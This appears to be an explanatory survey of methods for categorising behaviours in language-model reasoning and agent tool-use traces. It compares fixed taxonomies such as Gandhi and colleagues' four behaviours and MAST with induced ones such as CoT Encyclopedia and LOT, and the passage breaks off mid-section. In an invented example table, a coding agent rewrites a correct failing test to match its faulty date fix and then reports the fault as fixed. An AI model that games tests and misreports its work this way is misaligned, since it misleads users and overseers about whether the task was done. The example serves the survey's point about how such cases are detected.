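# Deriving categories of AI behaviour from reasoning and tool-use traces

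## What the traces contain and two ways to categorise them

Many large language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called a reasoning trace. Many can also use tools to search the web, run code, and open and edit files. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many turns, and its tool-use trace, or trajectory, is the ordered record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. Researchers read these traces to learn how a model goes about a task, which they cannot learn from its score.

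Traces are hard to read in large numbers, and *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) points out that, because they are free-form prose, they are hard to compare across tasks and models until someone labels their parts. Researchers therefore divide each trace into segments (a sentence, a paragraph, a step or a single tool call) and label each segment from a list of behaviours, such as "checks a result" or "abandons an approach". In a fixed taxonomy, they write the list before reading the traces under study, often borrowing from cognitive psychology. In an induced taxonomy, they derive the list from the traces themselves, now often by having a language model propose the categories. Researchers disagree about whether an induced taxonomy finds behaviours that nobody had thought to list, and whether its categories describe strategy or only surface style, meaning wording, format, length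 and vocabulary. They also disagree about how stable it is, meaning how far a second run on the same or resampled traces gives the same categories and assignments.

### Why training made the question pressing

Interest in such lists grew as developers began training models with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result and leaves the steps to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common form, in which the model produces completions for a set of prompts and a deterministic function checks them. The function gives a positive reward for a correct completion and zero for an incorrect one.

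The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers started from a base model, one without any later training for conversation or reasoning, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. The reward had two parts of equal weight: one for a correct answer, one for keeping to a format in which a pair of tags encloses the reasoning. For each question the model produced 16 outputs, and the training algorithm computed for output $i$, with reward $r_i$, the quantity

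$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Outputs that scored above their group's average became more likely, and those that scored below it became less likely. $A_i$ is one number for a whole output, which could run to thousands of tokens, so it does not distinguish a useful check in the middle from a pointless detour near the end.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The outputs grew longer, and DeepSeek reported that they included verification, reflection and the exploration of alternatives, which nobody had explicitly taught. Because nobody specified these steps in advance, researchers have to examine the outputs to find out what the training produced.

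The claim needs some qualification. Part of the evidence is a sudden rise in the word "wait" during reflections, but a model can write "wait" more often without checking anything. "Not taught" also applies only to R1-Zero, since the later R1 first learned from thousands of examples of conversational thinking. And the base model may already have had these behaviours, as *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues.

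Studies of models with tools reported similar behaviour. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, trained base models to use a code tool and saw them cross-check its output against their own reasoning without being told to. *ReTool* (2025) reports a model that repaired its own broken code although no training data showed such repairs. It also measures where in a response the code begins, as a fraction of total length, and this fraction fell during training. Such measures are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but researchers must first think of what to measure.

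Accuracy can also rise for quite different reasons, which the accuracy curve alone doesn't show. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and zoom into an image, and measured the gains and the harm from calling the tool separately. In that set-up, training on final answers reduced the harm more reliably than it taught models to correct the mistakes they made without the tool.

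### Deductive and inductive coding

Qualitative researchers faced the same problem long ago with interview transcripts. They call a label attached to an excerpt a code. Gale, Heath and colleagues (2013), in *Using the framework method for the analysis of qualitative data*, give the standard distinction between deductive and inductive coding. In deductive coding, the researcher chooses the codes beforehand from earlier literature, a theory or the research question. In inductive coding, the researcher develops codes by labelling anything in the material that might be relevant, which is called open coding, and then refines them.

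Gale and colleagues use heart disease as their example. Researchers can choose codes in advance if they want to know whether patients can give an accurate biomedical account of how their illness began, because that is close to a yes-or-no question. If they want to know how people construct such accounts, they need to develop codes from the interviews, since the answers may involve fate, cooking habits or grief, and nobody can list those beforehand. Gale and colleagues also allow a combined approach, and advise open coding of a few transcripts even in a mostly deductive study.

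The most developed inductive tradition is grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. As *Discriminating among grounded theory approaches* (Rieger, 2018) describes it, the analyst starts without an idea to prove, compares each piece of data with other data and with the existing codes and categories (constant comparison), and stops when new data bring no further insight (saturation). Its followers later split between Glaser's school, which holds that a detached observer discovers the categories, and Kathy Charmaz's constructivist school, which holds that researchers construct them. The same question arises when the coder is an annotator model, the language model that proposes categories or labels traces, because its categories may reflect the traces or the way the model tends to describe text.

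Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, apply the same two terms to reasoning traces. They call a study deductive if it uses a list of behaviours defined by researchers, such as the four from Gandhi and colleagues (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal). They object that such a list can leave out behaviours the researchers did not expect, such as a text-only model setting out to "visualize" a molecule, which in practice means writing out its structural formula.

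In practice researchers mix the two. For *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), two experienced programmers built a list by open coding 300 of 725 traces and then applied it to the other 425. They set aside the traces that did not fit, and from these they added one more category, Style Check. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, used grounded theory but started their list from an existing framework, and they coded 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in published papers instead of traces. Anyone who now applies their ten top-level actions to new trajectories is coding deductively, because the categories are fixed in advance.

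### From trace to vectors

Automated inductive coding usually follows these steps: segment the traces, describe each segment, embed the descriptions, cluster them, name the clusters, merge duplicates, and assign new segments. The analyst makes a choice at every step, and each choice can change the final categories.

Segmenting a trace requires choosing a unit. Tool-use traces have natural boundaries. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, splits a trajectory into messages, tool calls and observations, whereas Gao and colleagues split it into turns, each with an observation, a thought and an action. Reasoning traces have no such boundaries. A single sentence may be too short to make its purpose clear, and a paragraph may contain a plan, a calculation and a check. Chen and colleagues labelled traces in two ways, marking either whether a behaviour occurs anywhere in a trace or what each sentence does. When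 they used the labels to tell small Qwen3 models from the largest one, the sentence-level counts raised accuracy by 3–14%.

An annotator model then writes a short description of each segment. The analyst decides what the prompt asks for and how much of the surrounding trace the annotator gets. For *TRACES* (2026), GPT-4o-mini labelled 6,897 reasoning steps in its own words, producing 162 tags for one model's steps and 179 for another's. With only a few hundred tags, the researchers could merge them by hand instead of clustering them.

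Some pipelines skip the description and work from each segment's raw text, which takes less compute but tends to group segments by topic. Dar analysed 87,140 steps from four agents that judged security warnings in software. Text patterns written to detect behaviour produced categories such as tracing data flow and recovering from an error. Clustering the raw text of the same steps, separately for each tool, produced groups for SQL queries, redirects and container configuration. Both groupings are correct, but only the first describes what the agents did.

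An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have vectors that are close together. Analysts commonly measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The analyst must choose which embedding model to use, and that model's training determines which texts count as similar. "Let me check the tax figure" may well be closer to "The tax figure is 400" than to "I should verify the flight time", although an analyst studying strategy would want to group the two checks together.

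### Clustering

Clustering groups the vectors by similarity, without predefined labels. The analyst chooses an algorithm and its settings. The common algorithms fall into three families.

In k-means the analyst sets the number of clusters, $k$. The algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It is looking for the clusters $C_j$, with centres $\mu_j$, that make

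$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

as small as possible, though it may settle on a grouping that is merely better than its near neighbours. Different starting centres can therefore give different clusters from the same data. It is fast, which is why Dar uses it for very large collections. It also puts every segment somewhere, including those that resemble nothing else.

Hierarchical clustering, in its usual bottom-up form, starts with each segment as its own cluster, joins the two closest clusters, and repeats until one remains. The joins form a tree. Cutting the tree low gives many narrow categories ("recomputes a sum"), while a higher cut gives a few broad ones ("checks"). The analyst chooses where to cut and whether to measure the distance between two clusters by their nearest members, their farthest members or an average. The method has no random starting points,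 so the same vectors give the same tree unless some distances are tied. The standard version compares every pair of segments, which takes a lot of computation for large collections.

Density-based methods treat crowded regions of the embedding space as clusters. For DBSCAN, the analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A segment with at least that many others within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another are linked into a cluster, other segments within the radius of a core point join its cluster, and the algorithm marks the rest as noise. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, but the same radius applies everywhere. Agents repeat some actions almost word for word and phrase others in many different ways, and a radius that suits the first kind can turn the second into noise. HDBSCAN deals with this by considering the whole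 range of densities and, in its usual setting, keeping the clusters that persist longest across them. The analyst then mainly sets the minimum cluster size. Distances between long vectors tend to become similar, so analysts often compress the embeddings before using either method, which requires choosing settings for the compression too.

### From clusters to labels

Analysts usually name a cluster by showing a language model a sample of its segments and asking for a title and a definition. Their choice of sample and wording can influence the answer. The prompt in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* presents the sentences as sharing a role in the reasoning process and asks for the precise cognitive function they serve, along with what the category includes and excludes. A model given this prompt will probably supply a function even if the sentences share little besides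 vocabulary. Dar's simplest pipeline names each cluster from a few segments near its centre, without reference to the other clusters. The more careful version also uses segments from the edge, where a mixed cluster is easier to recognise.

Merging removes near-duplicates, such as "verifies the answer" and "double-checks the result". The analyst decides how alike two categories must be to merge, and who judges. Dar's software flags pairs of clusters whose centres have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, and an agent reads samples before merging any. A loose threshold can merge categories that differ in important ways. For example, checking a result by repeating the calculation and checking it by another method are close in wording, but only the second is likely to expose a mistake in the original method.

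The last step is to assign the segments that weren't used to build the list. The quick way is to put each one in the cluster with the nearest centre. The slower way is to have a model read the written definitions and choose one, preferably with a "none of these" option, like the "other" code that Gale and colleagues recommend keeping under every category. The choice of method matters most when the new segments come from a later checkpoint (a copy of the model saved further on in training), because the nearest-centre rule will put a behaviour that is new at that checkpoint into an old category. With either method, somebody should check the labels. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* used two language models to label the traces, and two people then relabelled a random sample.

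### One invented trace, labelled twice

In the following invented trace, an agent has to fix a shop's website that reads the date 03/04/2025 as 4 March, when British customers mean 3 April. The fixed list is real. According to Gao and colleagues, the developers of the coding agent SWE-agent used these five labels for its frequent command sequences: Reproduction, Localization (File), Localization (Line), Editing and Submission. The induced list is also invented, but a pipeline could return something like it from several hundred traces of one agent.

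| Segment | Fixed list | Induced list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches the code for the date function and finds the file | Localization (File) | Finds the code behind a reported fault |
| 2. Runs the function on 03/04/2025 and gets 4 March | Reproduction | Runs code to see what it does |
| 3. Changes the function to read the day first, for all customers | Editing | Changes how dates and currencies are read |
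| 4. Runs the tests; the one for American customers fails | No label fits | Runs code to see what it does |
| 5. Changes the expected date in the failing test | Editing | Rewrites a test after it fails |
| 6. Submits the work and reports the fault as fixed | Submission | Reports completion |

Under the fixed list, the trace looks like an ordinary repair with two edits. The second edit is the important one because the failing test was right and the agent changed it to agree with a faulty fix. The induced list puts that edit in a separate category. However, it groups segments 2 and 4 under running code, while the fixed list distinguishes reproducing a fault in segment 2 from testing a repair in segment 4. The induced label for segment 3, "dates and currencies", describes the topic of the shop's software and would be useless for comparing this agent with one that works on medical records. The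 five fixed labels would apply to any agent that repairs code.

Segment 5 gets its own category only because the imagined collection holds enough rewritten tests to form a cluster. If a test had been rewritten only once in a thousand traces, k-means would probably have grouped it with the other edits and DBSCAN would probably have marked it as noise. A researcher who already suspected test tampering and had put it on a fixed list of categories could have caught the single case.

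## The case for fixing the categories in advance

Users of a fixed list value it more for comparison than for catching rare events, such as one rewritten test in a thousand traces. If two research groups count "verification" under the same definition, they can compare their results directly. An induced list comes from one collection of traces, and its categories may have no counterpart in the next. Researchers can also check the definitions of a fixed list once, by having several people label the same segments and rewriting whatever causes disagreement, and then share the finished list. If the list comes from a theory of problem solving, the theory also gives a reason to expect the categories to matter. Clustering can show that many segments are alike, but not that the similarity is relevant to solving the problem.

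### Four behaviours and a number game

The best-known fixed list of categories for reasoning traces has four entries and comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). To investigate why the same reinforcement learning helps some models far more than others, the researchers trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

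Gandhi and colleagues looked for the difference in four behaviours:

- Verification: checking intermediate results systematically.
- Backtracking: explicitly giving up an approach after finding an error in it.
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into manageable steps.
- Backward chaining: starting from the target and working out what would lead to it.

They chose these behaviours because human experts use them, and because they differ from the linear reasoning common in language models and are easy to recognise in text. They used GPT-4o-mini for the labelling and, in the main text, report no comparison of its labels with human ones.

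Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, and Llama showed little of either. Even before training, Qwen used all four behaviours more often than Llama. This is only a correlation, but because the researchers had listed the behaviours in advance, they could run an experiment using training examples that contained them. They had another model, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, write five sets of Countdown solutions. One showed all four behaviours, one showed backtracking alone, and three combined backtracking with one of the others. They fine-tuned the models briefly on a set, which they call priming, and then ran the reinforcement learning again.

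Primed this way, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It stayed at about 30–35% when primed with control examples that had either empty reasoning or placeholder tokens of the same length as the real examples, so longer output alone did not help. Examples that showed the behaviours but reached only wrong answers worked as well as those with correct answers. In models primed with all four behaviours, backtracking and verification increased during training, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined.

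In a last experiment, Gandhi and colleagues used mathematical text instead of the game. They had Qwen-2.5-32B label 200,000 documents from two collections and found that backtracking and verification were rare. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents rich in these behaviours and one from documents with few of them, and had the same model rewrite both in a common format. Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning after further training on the rich set, but improved little after training on the other.

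Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours cause later improvement. The evidence is good for the list as a whole, though it comes from one game and models of three billion parameters, but it is weaker for individual behaviours. Every set that showed any of the behaviours included backtracking, so the results don't show whether verification alone would have been enough. Claude's solutions may also have had useful features not on the list.

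Late in training, Qwen stopped writing explicit checks, such as noting that a product was too high, and tried one combination after another until one worked. A labeller looking for such checks could record a fall in verification, although the model was still rejecting wrong combinations.

### Longer lists

Later researchers wanted finer distinctions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the "Psyche" of Large Reasoning Models*, drew seventeen categories from logic, education theory and cognitive psychology. They found that the double-checks a model makes after reaching an answer rarely change anything, which you couldn't tell by only counting how often it verifies its work.

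Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, took their list from education. Bloom's Taxonomy sorts thinking into six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct split each trace wherever the kind of thinking changed, and gave each step one level and a reason. Two people then labelled 1,633 steps from 100 samples. The usual measure of agreement in such checks is Cohen's kappa,

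$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two people reached 0.89 with each other, and the annotator model reached 0.92 and 0.91 with them.

Those values are high, but one of the two people was an author, and both worked from the prompt written for the model. The figures also cover only the labels. One author checked the boundaries between steps by looking through 50 samples.

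Using one list of categories for all seven models makes differences between their profiles easy to see. Evaluating made up 25.6% of steps for Qwen3-30B and 9.3% for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Creating stayed below 1% for every model, which Zoumpoulidi and colleagues link to the kind of problems they used. The prompt probably contributed too, because it reserved the label for a genuinely new path. The published definition of creating includes planning, but the prompt's worked example labels the opening plan as analysing.

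A researcher who relies on theory to justify a category still has to choose the theory, because different theories categorise the same behaviour differently. Schoenfeld's episode theory, which describes the stages of mathematical problem solving, puts repeating a question and paraphrasing it in the same category. Bloom's levels separate them, counting repeating as remembering and paraphrasing as understanding.

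One way to test the categories is to check whether they predict success. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the length of each trace, the share of each level and the transitions between levels. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, was 0.676, against 0.613 for length alone. Accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%. The levels therefore carry some information about correctness, but not much. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues list the narrow range of tasks, mostly mathematics, as a limitation.

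*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) takes a much broader list from cognitive science, with 28 elements that each have a source in the psychological literature. The elements fall into four groups: properties that valid reasoning must have, such as logical coherence; controls that choose and monitor strategies, such as self-awareness; ways of organising knowledge, such as cause and effect; and operations, such as verification and backtracking. The current version of the paper analyses 192,212 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The first version, which The Decoder covered in *New study maps how AI models think*, used 171,485 traces from 17 models and 54 from people.

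Li and colleagues argue that short lists mislead, because a model can look capable under one list and fail under another. They used their own list to compare people and models on the same 30 problems. Every element that people used also appeared in the model traces. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more frequent in the models, but self-awareness and awareness of context were more frequent in people. A study that looked only for verification and backtracking would have missed this difference.

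They also turned the categories into instructions. For each type of problem, they told models to follow the order of elements found in successful traces. Accuracy on loosely defined problems rose by 9.7 percentage points for the strongest models, while weaker models lost accuracy.

GPT-4.1 labelled the traces, marking the relevant passages and scoring each element as absent, partly present or present. Li and colleagues had refined its guidelines with human feedback on a pilot set of human traces. Most of the traces are model text, and guidelines that suit transcribed speech may suit a model's written reasoning less well. Li and colleagues warn that people thinking aloud leave practised steps unsaid, which may explain part of the gap in frequency. They also had few loosely defined problems outside text, so their conclusions about such problems rest on the text models.

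### Act-ONOMY, gathered and then fixed

Act-ONOMY, Gao and colleagues' list for agents, is a mixed case because they developed its categories from published descriptions and then fixed them. They started with six top-level categories from CoALA, a theoretical framework for language agents. A language model then compared each of 565 descriptions from 20 papers with the current list and suggested either an existing category or a new one. Six co-authors reviewed every suggestion. The list grew to 13 top-level categories, and after merging it had 10 actions, 46 subactions and 120 narrower "leaf" categories.

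Its validation shows how much work a usable definition takes. On an early test, two authors reached a kappa of only 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for subactions. They discussed their disagreements for about an hour and a half, wrote rules for the unclear boundaries, and then labelled 20 new sentences, where their kappa rose to 0.87 and 0.72. The annotator model's agreement with one of them was 0.74 and 0.71. Twenty sentences is a small sample for 46 subactions, and the sentences came from papers, which are tidier than raw trajectories.

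Gao and colleagues also looked for missing categories in papers they had set aside. They found no new actions, and the new subactions were minor variations on old ones. But new leaves kept appearing in a larger collection of 3,455 descriptions. This is unsurprising because the final list retains only 158 descriptions for its 120 leaves, so many leaves must rest on a single description. The ten actions are better supported, at least for describing what researchers report.

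Gao and colleagues acknowledge that papers may emphasise what an agent was designed to do and omit low-level behaviour that only a trace would show. They also say that their reliance on Claude Code during construction may have introduced bias.

### MAST, an induced list that became a standard

The most widely reused list of failure categories is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed it by analysing 150 traces of systems in which several agents work together, then used it to annotate more than 1,600 traces from seven such systems. Its fourteen failure modes fall into three groups. The first, system design, includes disobeying the task specification and repeating steps. The second, misalignment between agents, includes ignoring another agent's input. The third, checking the work, includes stopping too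 early and approving a wrong result.

MAST's developers therefore derived its categories from those 150 traces and then fixed them. Researchers now apply it as a fixed list, but its categories reflect the systems that produced the traces. Many other fixed lists began in a similar way, since psychologists also arrived at many of their categories by watching people solve problems.

Fixing the list has made it possible to compare failures across systems and conditions. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the fourteen modes to over 1,600 failed trajectories of agents that could consult a stronger model. On a software benchmark, verification failures were common in every condition. Agents often ignored the advice when they did not decide for themselves when to consult the stronger model. These comparisons can mislead, because several modes can occur only if agents communicate, and a system without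 communication will score zero on those however badly it performs.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that, under MAST labels, 71% of successful Gemini-3-Flash traces and 59% of failed ones contained repeated steps. Repetition may simply be part of exploring a problem. Calling it a failure mode was a judgement about earlier systems, and reusing the labels showed that it does not hold everywhere.

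A team that borrows a list of categories should check it again on its own material, because agreement depends on the annotators and the traces as well as the definitions. *Aegis* (2025) reports that human annotators in the original MAST work reached a kappa of 0.88 with one another, and that an annotator model reached 0.77 with people. *Aegis* also inserted MAST errors into trajectories, and three experts reached 0.85 when labelling them. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four broader categories, and three trained annotators reached only 0.62 on the main category of each failure. These figures are not strictly comparable, because inserted errors are probably easier to recognise than natural ones and the four categories overlap.

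### Behaviours missing from the list

The main objection to a fixed list is that it cannot be used to count behaviours it does not name. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) concerns agents that work for different parties and keep their information private. Several of its failure modes have no equivalent in MAST, such as a useful capability going undiscovered. Some MAST modes cannot arise in this setting because they apply only to agents that share one process. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents forecasting an event drifted to the midpoint of their estimates in order to agree, and no single MAST mode described this behaviour.

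People found these gaps by reading the traces and noticing the poor fit. An annotator model that must choose a label can hide a gap by choosing the nearest one. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that 28.4% of Phi-4-reasoning's steps were labelled as remembering, more than double the share in most of the other models. The fixed list revealed that something was unusual, but they learned what it was only by reading some traces, in which the model often ended by repeatedly restating its answer and the required format. Their definition of remembering included restating, so a model stuck in repetition looked like one that recalled many facts.

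Users of fixed lists reply that a list can be partial and still useful. Gandhi and colleagues say that theirs is not exhaustive, and suggest two further candidates, making analogies and recognising what one already knows. Their experiment needed only four behaviours, defined well enough to add to or leave out of the training data. Broader surveys usually deal with gaps by keeping the list open. In Gao and colleagues' software, an annotator model can propose a new category when none fits, and the user decides whether to add it. Users can submit additions of general interest for the next release, and releases are numbered so that later readers know which version produced a given count.

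Adding a category when a behaviour does not fit answers part of the objection, but it makes traces somewhat harder to compare, because some segments may move from old categories to the new one and earlier traces then need relabelling. It also depends on the annotator noticing that a behaviour does not fit. Gao and colleagues concede that a widely adopted vocabulary can constrain how researchers describe behaviour outside it, and an annotator with 120 leaf categories to choose from will usually find one that seems close enough.

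## The case for letting a language model propose categories of reasoning

Proponents of induced taxonomies start from that last problem. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed list confines the analysis to what researchers already know. They say the four behaviours listed by Gandhi and colleagues, for example, cannot cover strategies that are new or peculiar to one model. They repeat the argument in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, calling fixed lists "constrained by human intuition".

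*Discover the distinguishing and effective reasoning patterns among LLMs via an LLM*, from the same conference, adds that new patterns of reasoning emerge during reinforcement learning and that existing lists overlook them. It also argues against having people derive the categories by reading traces, because this is hard to do for large collections. For *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, two programmers had to label 725 traces from only 145 tasks, because five models answered each task. They chose the number of tasks for a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error.

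A language model can clearly read more traces than two programmers. It is harder to show that its categories depend less on theory than theirs, because the model learned to describe reasoning from human writing, which includes plenty of psychology, and researchers write its prompt.

Two methods from 2025 use this approach. In CoT Encyclopedia, the annotator describes how responses might differ, and an algorithm clusters the descriptions. In LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), the annotator compares traces from two models, and a statistical test then shows whether the differences hold in other traces.

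### CoT Encyclopedia

CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace. Lee and colleagues collected responses from three 32-billion-parameter models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B) to questions from GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500 (mathematics). GPT-4o was the annotator.

Most pipelines of the kind described earlier cluster segments of traces. Lee and colleagues instead cluster criteria, which are ways one response might differ from another, and they don't label any traces until the fifth and last stage.

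The first stage starts from a set of questions and responses, $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$. GPT-4o reads a whole response and proposes several criteria. Each criterion $c_j$ must have a descriptive name and two contrasting patterns, $s_j^A$ and $s_j^B$, such as "Analytical Perspective" with "top-down" and "bottom-up". For a response about the speed of light in moving glass, GPT-4o's suggestions included conceptual insight versus applying a formula, and checking a result in several ways versus relying on one. For a response about identifying a compound, they included analysing the spectrum versus consulting the literature, a contrast that makes little sense outside the laboratory sciences. This stage produced 4,057 criteria.

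Asking for opposites limits what the annotator can propose. For example, repeatedly restating the required answer format is a behaviour worth recording, but it has no natural opposite, so the annotator must invent one or leave the behaviour out.

In the second stage, an embedding model $E$ (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large) turns each criterion into a vector. The input is the name and both patterns joined into one string:

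$$\mathbf{e}_j = E(\text{concat}(c_j, s_j^A, s_j^B))$$

Two criteria with different names can therefore have similar vectors if their patterns are alike.

The third stage reduces the 4,057 criteria to a short list by bottom-up hierarchical clustering. The distance between two criteria is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This gives clusters $G_1, \dots, G_k$, with $k$ much smaller than the number of criteria. Lee and colleagues represent each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others:

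$$c_\ell^* = \arg\min_{c \in G_\ell} \sum_{c' \in G_\ell} d(c, c')$$

A medoid is a criterion that GPT-4o wrote, so people can read it. The more common choice, the centroid, is the average of the vectors and usually corresponds to no actual text.

### Why there are six dimensions

Lee and colleagues cut the tree without a distance threshold, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette scores. The silhouette of criterion $j$ is

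$$s(j) = \frac{b(j) - a(j)}{\max\{a(j),\, b(j)\}}$$

where $a(j)$ is its average distance to the other criteria in its own cluster and $b(j)$ is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the criterion fits its cluster well, a value near 0 puts it on a border, and a negative value suggests that it belongs elsewhere. Analysts usually compute the average for several values of $k$ and prefer the value with the highest average. In this case the procedure gave six clusters, whose medoids became the six dimensions:

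| Dimension | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical perspective | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| Scope of approach | Focused | Broad |
| Reasoning type | Inductive | Deductive |
| Idea development | Sequential | Parallel |
| Verification focus | Data-driven | Hypothesis-driven |
| Clarification approach | Iterative | Immediate |

Lee and colleagues do not report the scores for other numbers of clusters, so readers cannot tell whether six was clearly better than five or nine. The silhouette score measures only how compact and well separated the clusters are in the embedding space, so it can justify using six clusters to summarise GPT-4o's 4,057 suggestions, but not the claim that models reason along six dimensions.

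Each dimension stands for about 676 criteria on average, which is heavy compression. Lee and colleagues checked whether the choice of representative mattered by replacing the medoid with the most frequent criterion, the one in the densest area, or the one with the highest silhouette. Five of the six dimensions stayed the same. The sixth, clarification approach, became "clarity on steps" under the density rule and "computation style" under the silhouette rule. These three names describe different ideas, so that cluster is probably a mixture.

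Psychologists and philosophers would already know most of the six contrasts, which casts some doubt on the claim that the method escapes human intuition. The contrasts also overlap. A response that works from examples to a general rule is inductive, but many readers would also call it bottom-up and data-driven.

### From dimensions to profiles

In the fourth stage, GPT-4o writes a rubric for each dimension. For both patterns it gives a short definition, three or four distinguishing characteristics and two brief examples. In the fifth stage it reads each response again and decides which pattern fits better. The result for response $i$ on dimension $\ell$ is

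$$z_{i,\ell} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response fits pattern A} \\ 0 & \text{if it fits pattern B} \end{cases}$$

GPT-4o is prompted to look for passages that support either pattern before deciding which one dominates. Each response gets a row of six ones and zeros, which allows 64 profiles, and GPT-4o also writes a prose report on its reasoning. Averaging a column over a model's responses gives a figure for the whole model. On MATH-500, for example, 55.6% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses counted as broad in scope, compared with 33.2% of QwQ-32B's.

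These percentages depend on a forced choice. A long trace may explore many possibilities and then concentrate on one, but it still gets a single label for scope, and there is no option for "neither". The clarification approach dimension again looks doubtful. When Lee and colleagues later turned the dimensions into instructions for steering models, the instruction for the "immediate" pattern was to ask comprehensive questions at the start. A model answering a benchmark question has nobody to ask, yet every response in the analysis received a value on this dimension.

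The list of dimensions also changes with the tasks, which Lee and colleagues regard as an advantage over a fixed list. Some benchmarks produced criteria that a list made for mathematics would not have included. Arena-Hard, a benchmark for following users' instructions, produced a new criterion about understanding the user, and safety benchmarks produced contrasts such as preventing risk versus engaging with it, and open discussion versus censorship.

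But the tasks may influence the criteria too much. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with two Qwen models that had no training for long reasoning and obtained criteria much like those from the reasoning models. They conclude that the criteria depend more on the benchmark than on the model's output. If so, a model that reasons in a new way about old questions might not change the list much, even though the original argument for the method was that it could find new ways of reasoning.

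Small changes in the list can also mislead. For the three reasoning models, "verification focus" contrasts data-driven with hypothesis-driven checking, but for the two Qwen models it contrasts checking against principles with checking numbers. The two sets of percentages therefore measure different things, even though they share a heading.

GPT-4o proposes the criteria, writes the rubrics and applies them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect the model's biases, and a bias in the first stage can pass unnoticed through the later stages because they use the same model. They asked people to judge the results, who mostly found them reasonable, but none of the five stages includes a test that the dimensions could fail.

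### LOT

LOT has such a test. *Their thoughts tell who they are*, the project page for the method, describes LOT as a simulation of inductive coding. Chen, Mao and colleagues first presented LOT in September 2025, and *Discover the distinguishing and effective reasoning patterns among LLMs via an LLM* is the retitled conference version. Its abstract describes LOT as a kind of automatic prompt engineering, in which an algorithm improves the instructions for a language model. Both versions report the same twelve models and the same range of accuracies.

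The aim is to find differences between two models, A and B, starting from an empty list of features. The annotator, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads one trace from each model on the same question and writes down the reasoning behaviours that distinguish them, such as "evaluating the complexity of the problem". Each of these features gets a name, a definition and an example from the traces.

The prompt lets the model propose a behaviour that occurs seven times in one trace and three times in the other, or once in one and never in the other. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so LOT has to check them on more data.

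The list starts out empty, but the prompt includes existing theories of reasoning from the first comparison. Its examples of reasoning behaviours are the same four that Gandhi and colleagues chose, and it also names stages of problem solving, such as planning and verifying the solution. The annotator has instructions to treat these as guidance and go beyond them.

Next, the annotator applies the proposed features to a larger set of traces from both models, turning each trace into a vector $x$ with one entry per feature. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of labelling, each with its own encoding. For the presence encoding, the annotator reads the two models' traces side by side and records each feature as 1 or 0. Reading them together may make it more likely to find contrasts. For the frequency encoding, the annotator labels each trace sentence by sentence, with the option of marking a sentence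 as outside the taxonomy, and each entry in the vector is the feature's count.

Chen and colleagues then fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a trace came from model A:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_c \beta_c x_c)}}$$

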